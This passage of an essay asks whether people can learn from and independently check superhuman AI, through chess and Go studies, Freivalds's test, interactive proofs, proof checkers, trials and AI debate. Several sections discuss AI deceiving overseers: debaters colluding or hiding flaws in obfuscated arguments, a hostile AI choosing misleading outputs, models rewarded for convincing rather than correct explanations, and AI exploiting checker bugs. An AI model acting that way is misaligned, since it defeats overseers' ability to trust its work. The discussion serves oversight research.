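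In one experiment, 43 undergraduates worked on an invented chemistry problem. They had to learn a concept with the same structure as "grandparent", in which two substances are linked through a third. Of the 22 students who had to work out the rule from examples, 13 tried and one succeeded. The other 21 then averaged 1.76 correct answers out of 7 on a test of the concept. After reading rules that a program called Metagol had learned from the same examples, they averaged 5.24. Another 21 students, who read the rules without first trying to find them, averaged 4.33, which was not significantly different from 5.24.

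The students may have learned less from the rules than their improvement suggests. If the test followed the format of the researchers' earlier one, five of its seven questions were yes-or-no, and guessing on those would have earned about 2.5 points. Many students had presumably given up before they saw the rules, so some of the gain may have come from trying again. Still, a concept can clearly be hard to find but easy to use once someone states it, in which case people depend on the program only temporarily.

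The concept was also short and had a familiar equivalent. In the earlier experiment, with 78 students, those who correctly named the relation that a set of rules described also got more questions about it right. For "grandparent", they averaged 6.56 out of 7, compared with 5.04 for those who named it wrongly. The name may have helped them understand the rules, or they may have found the name because they already understood them. If names help, people will find it harder to learn concepts that no human language has a word for.

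### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without using human games. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found many human chess concepts in its neural network. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) found that the early layers of another chess network encode human concepts, but that deeper layers drift away from them. A program might therefore share enough concepts with people for them to learn from it, and also have some that are new to them.

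Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to extract new concepts from AlphaZero and teach them to grandmasters. They represented a concept as a list of numbers, *v*, giving the weight of each artificial neuron in one layer of the network. To find a concept, they used the way AlphaZero chooses a move, which is to search through possible continuations. They compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones it had considered, and looked for a *v* that gave the preferred continuation a higher score at every step. In symbols, they minimised ‖*v*‖<sub>1</sub>, the sum of the sizes of the numbers in *v*, subject to

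*v* · *z*<sub>t</sub><sup>+</sup> ≥ *v* · *z*<sub>t</sub><sup>−</sup> for every step *t*,

where *z*<sub>t</sub><sup>+</sup> and *z*<sub>t</sub><sup>−</sup> are the activity of the neurons at step *t* of the preferred and the worse continuation. Minimising the sum tends to set most of the weights to zero, which keeps the concept simple. For plans that aim to prevent something, the inequality points the other way.

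This produces many candidates, including both familiar ideas and patterns that fit only one position. To find advanced ideas, Schut and colleagues used positions where two versions of AlphaZero of slightly different strength disagreed about the best move. They then checked whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero, which agreed with the teacher on fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained this pupil on some of these positions and tested it on others. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.

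To check for novelty, they tried to reconstruct each remaining concept from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in human games. They kept only the concepts they could reconstruct more accurately from AlphaZero's games, which eliminated 27.1% of those left after the first stage. At these rates, about 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both stages.

Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then took part in the teaching experiment. Each worked on three or four concepts, 13 in total. They first solved a set of puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts to them.

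| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero took a seemingly pointless detour, using the bishop to provoke a pawn move near the black king before retreating it to the same square. The pawn move exposes the king, so several moves later White can give up the queen for two lesser pieces and come out ahead. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice loses. On this concept, the grandmaster solved none of four puzzles before the teaching and two of four afterwards.

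Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for this average, which would make chance a very unlikely explanation. The evidence is weaker if each concept counts as one observation, because the standard error calculated from their counts is then at least 0.3. They call the result a proof of concept and say a larger study is needed.

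The experiment's main weakness is that it had no control group of players. The grandmasters might have improved because they got used to the puzzles, or because AlphaZero's solutions prompted them to look for strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility but think it less likely with players who routinely look for such moves. They did run a control on the pupil network, which improved much less after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. A similar test on people would show some players solutions unrelated to the concepts.

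The scoring was also strict, since only AlphaZero's own move counted as correct. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, describes players who mentioned AlphaZero's move but did not choose it, and who therefore understood more than their scores show.

If the gains are real, the grandmasters passed part of the switched-off test, since they applied the ideas to new positions without AlphaZero's help. They could also defend a move by working through the likely replies. It's less clear whether they could explain the general concept behind it. Even the researchers found it hard to say what some positions illustrating the same concept had in common, and they warned that their descriptions might not fully capture the concept.

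The scores also give some indication of how well a grandmaster could oversee AlphaZero by judging its moves. If one of these players had rejected every move she would not have chosen herself, she would have rejected AlphaZero's move in 27 of the 51 puzzles, even after the teaching. A real overseer could ask to see the continuation before deciding, and might then accept many more moves. But she would be relying on AlphaZero to show her the replies that mattered.

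### Professional Go after AlphaGo

In the second game of its match against Lee, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move that its developers thought a human would choose about one time in 10,000, according to *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026). Strong Go programs became available to other players over the following year or so.

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of each game. They scored each move with KataGo, a superhuman Go program. KataGo estimated the player's chance of winning after the actual move and after the move it would have chosen, and the score was 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If KataGo's choice gave a 55% chance of winning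 and the professional's gave 52%, the professional's move scored 97.

Scores were almost flat for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016. Shin and colleagues also identified the first move in each game that created a sequence not found in any earlier game in the records. These novel moves began to come earlier in the game, and their scores rose by about 1.1 points, compared with 0.6 for other moves. Before AlphaGo, novel moves scored about 0.6 points lower than other moves on average. Afterwards, they scored only about 0.1 points lower.

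Each player makes about 30 of the first 60 moves, so a gain of 0.6 percentage points per move would, by KataGo's estimate, raise a player's chance of winning by about 18 percentage points against an opponent who had not improved, though most opponents had improved too.

Several results suggest that professionals learned something they could apply to unfamiliar positions, rather than simply memorising the programs' moves. The roughly 60% of human moves that didn't match KataGo's choice also got better. So did moves 21 to 50, although by move 21, 99% of games had entered a sequence that nobody had played before. Players also responded better when their opponent had just departed from KataGo's preferred line, where a memorised sequence would no longer help.

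The study has no comparison group of professionals without access to AI. The long flat period makes it unlikely that the timing was a coincidence, but some of the later moves may have come from AI programs. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) mentions reports of players cheating with AI programs in professional Go after the pandemic had moved more matches online.

The novelty may not have lasted. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026), a review, reports that superhuman AI caused only a modest, short-lived disruption when viewed against four centuries of recorded Go. The variety of openings had peaked in the early 1980s and was already declining before the programs arrived. This is consistent with the improvement in quality, because players could settle on new standard openings that are better than the old ones.

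Other changes in play have lasted longer. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) analysed professional games from 1980 to 2026 for "strategic tension", a measure of how strongly different parts of a position depend on one another. (It is the spectral radius, or largest eigenvalue in absolute size, of a matrix of those dependencies.) Professionals now sustain more tension than they did before AI, and nearly as much as superhuman programs do. This is evidence that they play more like the programs, but not necessarily that they play better, since higher-ranked human players generally sustain less tension.

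Tournaments ban help from computers, so every serious game tests what players can do without AI. Players' dependence on AI for choosing moves seems largely temporary, but their dependence on it for checking ideas looks more lasting. If two professionals disagree about a new opening move, the quickest way to settle it is to check with a program, and they have no better authority to consult.

### Players below the top level

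Grandmasters and Go professionals have the background to learn from a bare sequence of moves, but most people don't. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) found that the continuations chess engines recommend are often too difficult for most players, especially non-experts. An engine may evaluate a position as winning when the win depends on a series of moves that a club player would never find. She might do better with a slightly worse move whose consequences she understands.

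Explanations in words might help people understand and use more of this knowledge. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* tested eight language models, four of them frontier systems, on explaining why an engine prefers one move to another. Their explanations often relied on surface features of the position and missed concepts that a player could use in other positions. The paper proposes a method, BinProp, that first finds reusable concepts and then uses them to explain moves.

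Learning from the same programs may also make players more alike. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) found less variety in the openings of groups of chess players that had used more AI analysis, with a correlation of −0.59. If everyone learns from similar programs, human experts may come to share the programs' mistakes. Asking several experts would then be a less independent check than it seems.

### Programs as judges of human learning

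The grandmaster study and the Go study both relied on AI to measure whether people had improved. Schut and colleagues counted AlphaZero's move as the right answer, and Shin and colleagues used KataGo's estimates. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* argues that measuring improvement requires a superhuman program, because a program no stronger than the players could not detect an improvement beyond its own level.

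This would be a serious problem if the program scoring the moves tended to make the same errors as the program the players had learned from. A professional who copied a mistake could then receive a higher score for it. Results between human players might not reveal the mistake, because their opponents might have copied it too. Nor would those results show whether the whole profession had improved, since one player's win is another's loss. Researchers could rely less on a program's evaluations by matching players from different years against the same fixed program and counting the wins.

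Superhuman Go programs do make such errors. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo. It won by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing them, a threat KataGo did not detect. Other leading Go programs had the same weakness. One of the researchers, Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method from the program's games. He then won 14 of 15 games against a strong KataGo-based player without help from a computer.

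Pelrine needed AI to discover the weakness but not to exploit it, so his dependence was temporary. He also gained reasons that didn't depend on AI for rejecting some of KataGo's evaluations. KataGo could rate its position as winning until shortly before it lost the ring, but anyone who knew the rules could see who had won.

### What games have that most fields lack

Chess and Go have fixed, known rules, so a computer can play millions of games against itself without any risk that the real game works differently. A person can also set up any position and try another move. In medicine, a simulated patient may differ from a real one in ways nobody has noticed, and a student cannot go back and give the same patient a different drug to see what would have happened.

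Games also end with a clear result, usually within hours. Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because it is easier to confirm that a concept is useful in chess than at the frontiers of science or medicine. The effects of an economic policy may take years to appear, and economists may still disagree about what caused them. A person who disagrees with an AI system has much less chance of showing that she is right without a clear result like Pelrine's wins.

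The ban on computer help also gives players a reason to maintain their own skills. Audiences want to watch people play, even though engines are far stronger. A hospital or company has no similar reason to keep staff working unaided once an AI system does the job better.

Finally, the programs' training did not reward them for misleading the people who learned from them. DeepMind trained AlphaZero to win games, and what a grandmaster came to believe had no effect on its reward. Grandmasters could therefore assume that the continuations they studied were its best attempt at good play, even if some were wrong. But developers train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers, which can reward an explanation for being convincing as well as for being correct. Someone who learns pharmacology from such a model has to consider why it gave an explanation as well as whether the explanation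 is right.

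## Checks that do not depend on the AI

Someone who distrusts an AI system's explanation can sometimes test the claim itself. The argument that people must depend on AI assumes they have no adequate way to do this in fields where it surpasses them. That is probably the argument's weakest premise, because testing an answer can take far less skill and effort than finding it. But the difficulty of testing varies widely between fields. Some claims take a few minutes to check, others take years, and for some nobody has a good check.

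### Testing a matrix product with coin tosses

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. If two matrices A and B each have 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, their product has 100 million entries. The ordinary method needs 10,000 multiplications for each entry, or a trillion altogether.

Suppose an AI system supplies a matrix C and claims that it is the product of A and B. In 1977 the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to test such a claim without repeating the work. Karlin, Alexandrova and Lei (2013), in *CSE525*, describe it as one of the first published uses of randomness in an algorithm. The test has four steps:

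1. Toss 10,000 coins and write down the results as a list r of zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the resulting list.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Reject C if the lists from steps 2 and 3 differ.

A correct C always passes, but a wrong one sometimes passes too. For example, if A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the AI gives 51 as the last entry. If both coins come up 1, step 2 gives (41, 93) and step 3 gives (41, 94), so the tester catches the error. If the second coin comes up 0, the column with the wrong entry is multiplied by 0 and the lists agree, so the test misses this error half the time.

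No error goes undetected more often than that. Let D be the matrix of errors, AB − C, and suppose it has a non-zero entry d in row i and column j. The two lists agree in position i only if the entries in row i of D, each multiplied by its coin, add up to zero. If the coin for column j is tossed last, the other coins have already settled the rest of the sum, and the last coin adds either 0 or d. At most one of these makes the total zero, so a round misses the error with probability at most one half. Each round uses new coin tosses, so 20 rounds all miss it with probability at most 1/2<sup>20</sup>, less than one in a million.

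Each round multiplies a matrix by a list three times, which takes 300 million multiplications of numbers. Twenty rounds take 6 billion, compared with a trillion for the ordinary method. The advantage grows with size, because doubling the number of rows and columns makes the test take four times as long but ordinary multiplication eight times as long. Lecture slides from Georgetown University describe a stronger version, in which r consists of the powers of a single random number from a large set. For matrices of this size, one round then has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of missing an error.

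The guarantee holds however capable the AI is, and whether its error is accidental or deliberate. But the AI must commit to C before anyone tosses the coins, because if it knew the list in advance, it could choose a wrong matrix that would pass the test. The overseer also needs a computer for the 6 billion multiplications, but she can use any machine she trusts, so the test gives her grounds for judging C that do not depend on the AI.

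### Questioning a stronger party

Computer scientists have extended this idea to conversations, which they call interactive proofs. A "verifier" with little computing power questions a much more powerful "prover". An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of a true claim. The verifier must also reject a false claim with high probability, even if the prover has unlimited computing power and tries to deceive it.

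Suppose a woman says she can taste the difference between two brands of cola, but her friend can't taste any. For each glass, he secretly tosses a coin to decide which brand to pour, then asks her to name it. If she is only guessing, she has less than a one in a million chance of getting 20 right in a row. He can become convinced that the colas taste different without tasting the difference himself, though he still won't know what it is.

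In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that a verifier with modest resources can use an interactive proof to check the answer to any question that a computer could settle with a reasonable amount of memory, even if settling it would take longer than the age of the universe. Such questions include who would win many kinds of board game with perfect play. However, the prover may need that long to produce the proof. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, in *Delegating computation*, developed a more practical version for ordinary computations, in which a server does the work and proves that the result is correct, and the client can check this in little more time than it takes to read the input.

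These methods require someone to specify the computation exactly. An overseer could use them to confirm that an AI system had run a climate model correctly, but not that the model was accurate about the climate.

### A counterexample that people can check by hand

In July 2026 AI settled the Jacobian conjecture, a famous mathematical question, with a three-line answer. The conjecture is about maps that turn each point (x, y, z) into a new point whose coordinates are polynomials in x, y and z, though it also covers other numbers of coordinates. The rates at which the three new coordinates change with x, y and z form a table of nine entries. The determinant of this table, a single number calculated from it, measures how the map stretches volume near a point. Where the determinant is not zero, the map is reversible near that point, because points close together go to different places.

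In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller asked whether a determinant with the same non-zero value everywhere guarantees that a polynomial map can reverse the whole thing. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that it does not. Using the AI model Claude Fable 5, he had found a map with these new coordinates:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

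To show that this is a counterexample, a person has to confirm that the map sends two different points to the same place, and that its determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere. The point (0, 0, −1/4) goes to (−1/4, 0, 0), since every term except z in the first line is zero. At (1, −3/2, 13/2), both 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy equal −1/2, so the new coordinates are:

- (−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(−1/2)(−1/2) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
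- −3/2 + 3(1/4)(13/2) + 3(9/4)(−1/2) = −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
- 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

The map sends both points to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send that point back to both.

The determinant takes longer, but Cook (2026), in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, calls it a tedious but simple calculus exercise. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, list all nine rates of change. They become shorter if we write u for 1 + xy:

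| New coordinate | Change with x | Change with y | Change with z |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3yu²z + y³(6u + 1) | 3xu²z + y(12u² − 3u − 1) | u³ |
| Second | (9u² − 6u)z + y²(18u − 6) | 6x²uz + 27u² − 30u + 4 | 3xu² |
| Third | 8 − 6u − 3x²z | −3x² | −x³ |

To calculate the determinant, take each entry in the last column and multiply it by the determinant of the four entries outside its row and column. Then add the three results, with a minus sign for the middle one. Sorted by powers of z, they are:

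| Part of the determinant | From u³ | From 3xu² | From −x³ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z² terms, divided by x⁴u⁴ | 18 | −27 | 9 | 0 |
| z terms, divided by x²u² | 90u³ − 120u² + 12u | −135u³ + 180u² − 18u − 9 | 45u³ − 60u² + 6u + 9 | 0 |
| Terms without z | 108u⁶ − 270u⁵ + 174u⁴ − 14u³ | −162u⁶ + 405u⁵ − 261u⁴ + 3u³ + 15u² | 54u⁶ − 135u⁵ + 87u⁴ + 11u³ − 15u² − 2 | −2 |

Everything cancels except −2, which completes the check.

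Someone who doubts her algebra can also test the determinant at random points, much as in Freivalds's test. The determinant is a polynomial of degree at most 18. If it were not −2 everywhere, and she chose each coordinate at random from a million values, her chance of getting −2 would be at most 18 in a million.

Finding the map was much harder than checking it. In his blog post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Terence Tao wrote that a brute-force search would be very unlikely to succeed. A determinant of degree 18 can have 1,329 terms besides the constant, and all of them had to vanish, but a polynomial of degree seven, the highest degree in the map, has only 120 coefficients to adjust.

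A couple of days after the announcement, Cook asked Claude what mathematicians had believed before the counterexample was found. Claude replied that nobody had found one and that the problem was still open, presumably because its training data predated the discovery. Anyone who had checked the arithmetic knew this was wrong without asking another AI system.

The check shows that the conjecture is false but not why this map works. Tao soon gave an explanation by rebuilding the map from the product of a linear polynomial and a quadratic one, which is a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them can serve as the linear polynomial, so three different starting points lead to the same result. But he had no fully satisfying geometric explanation for one step.

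Van den Essen (2026), in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, derived essentially the same map by hand. He started from a simple polynomial that has factors, which no coordinate of a reversible polynomial map can have, and made the simplest choice he could at each later step. He had worked on the conjecture since 1985 without finding a counterexample, and he took the idea for his starting point from Alpöge's map, so his derivation is weak evidence that people would have found one without AI. It is good evidence that they now understand this one, and so their dependence on AI was temporary.

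### Proof checkers and the specification gap

If a proof is too long to check by hand, its author can write it in a formal language and run it through a proof checker, such as Lean or Isabelle. The checker applies simple rules. For example, if one line establishes A and another establishes that A implies B, a later line may state B. The checker rejects the proof if any step does not follow from the rules. The result does not depend on who wrote a step or how plausible it looks.

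Lean accepts a proof only after it has passed through what Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, calls a "small trusted kernel". Such a system also contains libraries, search tools and often AI models that fill in missing steps. A fault in any of these can block a valid proof, but the kernel should still reject an invalid one. Because the kernel is small, experts can read all of it and write their own versions to compare. This matters more when AI writes the proofs, since an AI that tries thousands of ways to get a proof accepted might stumble on a bug in one kernel. Several independently written kernels are much less likely to share that bug.

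Even a perfect kernel can establish only the formal statement it receives, which may differ from the claim people care about. This difference is called the specification gap. For example, a reader who relies on Ramos and colleagues' check of the Jacobian counterexample can skip their proofs but has to read their definitions of a polynomial, a rate of change, a reversible map and a constant determinant.

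A small mistake in a definition could make the check worthless. Ramos and colleagues require the determinant to be constant and not zero. If they had left out "not zero", Isabelle would have accepted a proof that a map sending every point to the origin is a counterexample, because its determinant is zero everywhere and it has no inverse. To reduce the risk of such mistakes, they also proved that their definition of rates of change, which uses formal rules for manipulating symbols, agrees with the usual one from calculus.

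The specification gap is harder to close when the statement is complicated. OpenAI's weaker solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which added a force to the fluid equations, came with about 230,000 lines of Lean. Liu reports that critics disputed whether the formal statement matched the informal one. People who understood fluid equations had to compare the two, because running the checker again could not settle the dispute. The gap is smaller for the Riemann hypothesis, whose statement is short and standard.

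AI systems can also check proofs written in ordinary language, but this gives people less independence from AI. Liu reports that 12 rounds of review by three AI systems from two companies found no mistake in a number theory paper, and that OSVerify, a system Liu helped develop, then found one. In OSVerify, one AI agent points out possible errors and another tests whether they are real. When OSVerify identifies a faulty line, a mathematician can see the error for herself, but an AI's report that it found no errors gives her no specific line to check.

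### Trials

Doctors can test whether a drug helps people with diabetes by giving it to them, although no program can prove from axioms that it does. In a randomised controlled trial, researchers choose at random which patients receive the drug and which receive a placebo or the usual treatment. The groups should then differ only by chance and in their treatment. Trials work in the same way whether the drug came from a chemist, a folk tradition or an AI system.

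People can find out that a drug works without knowing why. Carter's *The Legibility Problem* gives the example of metformin, a diabetes drug that millions of people have taken over more than 70 years, though scientists still don't fully understand how it works. It came from herbal medicine, and chemists purified it before researchers tested it in animals and then in people.

Trials have serious limits as a check on AI. They often take years and need many patients, so if AI made many proposals at once, most would have to wait. They also miss rare harms. Suppose a drug kills one patient in 10,000, and 3,000 people take it in a trial. The chance that none of them dies from it is 0.9999<sup>3000</sup>, or about 74%. If millions of people later take the drug, it will kill hundreds of them.

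Trials miss delayed harms as well. From the 1940s, doctors gave many pregnant women a synthetic hormone called diethylstilbestrol. Researchers first linked it to a rare cancer in the women's daughters in 1971, a harm that no trial ending at birth could have revealed.

A drug trial is a less independent check on an AI system if that system proposes the drug, chooses which outcomes to measure and analyses the data, because a mistake about the drug could affect all three. People can keep the check largely independent by choosing the outcomes themselves and looking for harms that the AI did not predict.

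### Debate between AI systems

Some claims allow neither a formal proof nor a trial. An engineer may want to know whether a reactor design could fail in a way nobody has thought of, but she can't build 1,000 reactors and wait to see whether any fail. AI safety researchers have proposed debate for such cases. Two AI systems defend opposing answers, a person judges which has won, and the developers train the systems to win.

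The aim is to narrow a claim that is too large for anyone to judge down to one small step that a person can judge. One AI breaks its argument into parts. Its opponent disputes one part, the first AI breaks that part down further, and so on. If an argument has a million small steps and each round divides the disputed part into ten, it takes six rounds to reach a single step. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about this work, Sam Bowman said he hoped every answer people relied on would come down to something they fully understood, with the AI only a tool for getting there.

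The judge sees very little of the argument, and often she could not be shown all of it. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a calculation may be short for an AI but far too long even for the AI to write out in steps people can judge. Debate therefore gives the judge only partly independent grounds for accepting a conclusion. She can assess the last step herself, but she has to trust that the opposing AI led her to the weakest part of the argument. If the two systems colluded, or both missed the same flaw, the conclusion could be false even though the last step was sound.

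*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes another way debate can fail, even without collusion or a shared blind spot. In tests where people debated and judged physics questions, a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal flaw that was very hard for anyone to find, including its author. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is extremely hard to factor. Fast tests show that it is not prime, without revealing its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater argues that it is prime because it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these statements is false, but not which. If she could always tell, she could keep halving the range until she found a factor.

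The honest debater might prove that the number is not prime by showing that the fast test is reliable, but this argument is also long. Her opponent can reply that one of its steps must be wrong, though he can't say which. The judge sees two long arguments, each with an opponent who insists that it contains a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano do not think this trick would fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is much harder than testing for primes. They worried more about their physics questions, because for every question they could construct dishonest arguments that looked like honest ones.

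Random spot checks would not solve the problem. If one step in a million is wrong and the judge examines 1,000, she has a 99.9% chance of missing it. In Freivalds's test, a single wrong entry among 100 million affects half of all rounds, because every entry in C contributes to the lists being compared. Most arguments in ordinary language don't have this property. But if an argument is robust enough to fail only when at least 1% of its steps are wrong, examining 1,000 steps would almost certainly reveal at least one of the errors. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust arguments small enough or robust enough to check this way, but that many important decisions rest on arguments that are neither.

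*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes rules under which the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, divides its argument into parts as before. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each part is true. The prover then chooses a part whose probability it thinks is too high or too low, and the debate continues there.

Suppose an argument has 100 parts, exactly one is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator can tell which. The estimator can give each part a 99% chance of being true. If the parts were independent, the chance that all of them were true would be only about 37%, too low to support the conclusion with confidence. To win, the prover would have to show that one of the estimates was clearly wrong. Because it doesn't know where the flaw is, it gains nothing from having hidden the flaw so well.

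This solution requires an honest argument to be "stable", meaning that small changes in the probabilities assigned to its parts do not overturn its conclusion. Stability is needed because the prover can gain little by disputing estimates that are only slightly too low, such as 99% for each of 100 true parts. The solution also requires the estimator to have computing power comparable to the prover's, training to bring both systems close to their best strategies, and the judge to be right about the final steps. For scientific arguments, stability seems the most doubtful of these assumptions. Many have redundant support, such as several independent measurements of the same quantity, but a long derivation can fail because of one wrong sign.

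### Yudkowsky and Christiano on checkable outputs

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that no AI output is both "humanly checkable" and powerful enough for a "pivotal act", an action big enough to stop anyone from building an AI that would destroy humanity. He reasons that a plan people could not have devised themselves must use facts about the world that they do not know, so they cannot predict everything it will do. He adds that an AI that intends harm can choose outputs that will deceive the people who inspect them.

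Yudkowsky compares this to showing someone in the thirteenth century the complete design of an air conditioner. They would not understand why it produces cold air, because they would not know the physics it relies on. They could still build one and feel the air, but he is concerned with actions that leave no chance to try again if the first attempt goes wrong.

Paul Christiano replied the same month that this claim was probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He argued that in practically every area of research and development, checking an idea is much easier than coming up with it. He also rejected the assumption that safety depends on one decisive act. AI systems could help by contributing to AI safety research or demonstrating the dangers of unsafe systems, and people could evaluate that work piece by piece.

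The Jacobian counterexample supports Christiano's general point, since nobody had found one in 87 years but a student can check it in an afternoon. However, everything that matters about a polynomial map is in the calculation, whereas the effects of a new organism or a financial reform depend on the rest of the world.

Researchers' experience is also mostly with honest mistakes, and deliberate flaws can be much harder to find. In 2024 Andres Freund, a software engineer, discovered that someone had hidden a back door in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool whose code anyone could read. The culprit had spent about two years winning the trust of the project's maintainer. Freund began to investigate because logins on his computer were taking about half a second longer than usual.

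Christiano himself, writing with Barnes two years before his reply, described arguments that are easier to construct than to refute. Still, his position seems stronger for ordinary research, where people can work in small steps and discard what fails. Yudkowsky's seems stronger for a single large action that nobody can undo, particularly if the AI proposing it might be hostile. Even if Yudkowsky is right about such actions, people may still be able to test AI outputs in most fields.

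### Where independent checks exist

People can check AI most easily in fields where they can state a claim exactly and test it mechanically. These include much of mathematics and many kinds of computation. If an AI system gives the factors of a large number, anyone can check them by multiplying.

Checks also work well where experiments are quick, cheap and easy to repeat. A chemist can make a compound and measure its melting point, and a forecaster can compare tomorrow's weather with today's prediction. Medical researchers can check a treatment's common, early effects well but its rare or late effects only weakly. Claims are hardest to check when they concern events that happen once, take decades or would be disastrous to test. Examples include claims about the long-term effects of a constitutional reform or the safety of an AI system far more powerful than any before it.

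The premise about testing is therefore false for many fields. However, the premise covers both an AI's results and its reasons, and most of these checks test only the results. A doctor can defend prescribing metformin by citing trials, without an AI system. But she can't learn from the trials alone whether it will help a kind of patient that nobody has studied. Unless she understands the mechanism, she has to wait for another trial or ask someone who claims to know.

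## The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in late 2026

Mathematicians were in a similar position in November 2026, when an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared. Within a day they had excellent reasons to accept the result, but nobody, including the man who announced it, could explain the whole proof.

The zeta function gives a complex number for every complex number except 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that this function equals zero only at the negative even numbers and at numbers whose real part is 1/2.

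The positions of these zeros limit how much the number of primes can differ from its expected value. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026) gives the example of the first trillion whole numbers, where a standard formula predicts about 37.6 billion primes and is off by only 38,262. If the hypothesis is true, a theorem that Lowell Schoenfeld published in 1976 guarantees that the error there is below about 1.1 million, and it also limits the error for numbers so large that nobody could count the primes below them.

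Few mathematicians doubted the hypothesis. *The Riemann Hypothesis and Prime Numbers* (2026) mentions a database of more than 103 billion zeros, all with real part 1/2. James Maynard of the University of Oxford, a winner of the Fields Medal, said that what mathematicians really wanted to know was why it was true, according to a news report reproduced in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*

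### What Alpöge and Claude each contributed

Levent Alpöge, who had announced the Jacobian counterexample in July, had planned for this problem since he was a student. The final effort took about six weeks. His timeline begins on 6 October with the "Stepanov determinant", which came from OpenAI. On the same day, OpenAI announced its proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, the weaker statement that the real parts of all the zeros stay below some number less than 1. Alpöge and Claude therefore started partly from what another company's AI had found.

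The new proof adapts an argument about polynomials. Number theorists often study a simpler setting in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers, and André Weil proved a counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis there in the 1940s. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov found a more elementary way to prove such results. To show that an equation has few solutions, he constructed a polynomial with a repeated zero at every solution. For example, (x − 2)³ has a triple zero at 2. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repetitions, so if every solution is a tenfold zero, there are at most 100 solutions.

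Mathematicians detect repeated zeros by differentiating the polynomial. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of differentiation, so the argument did not carry over. In his note, which the blog thezvi quotes, Alpöge says he thought of combining two techniques that already worked together in a simplified problem. He then guided Claude to a similar setting for the real problem. Claude suggested imitating repeated zeros with a chain of "theta lifts", which turn one highly symmetric function into another. Bounding a sum over the numbers up to X would take about √X lifts, or 1,000 when X is a million. Alpöge thought this suggestion would astonish other mathematicians, and wrote that there were tens of others like it.

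Outsiders can't tell exactly how much Alpöge and Claude each contributed, because Alpöge has not disclosed his prompts or how much computing power he used, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. He clearly directed the search, but he wrote that Claude far outpaced him near the end and acknowledged that he did not yet understand all the mathematics in the proof. He therefore depended on Claude to find important steps, and he presumably still needed Claude or other specialists to explain some of them.

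On 20 November Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean code, without a paper. He thought a version in ordinary language would be unreadable, and said he had generated one that was more than 250,000 pages long. Many news outlets repeated this figure, but Head Topics reports that he later said it was a joke.

### Checking the proof in a day

The next day, two groups announced that they had full confidence in the proof. They were the Lean FRO, a non-profit that develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's main library of definitions and theorems.

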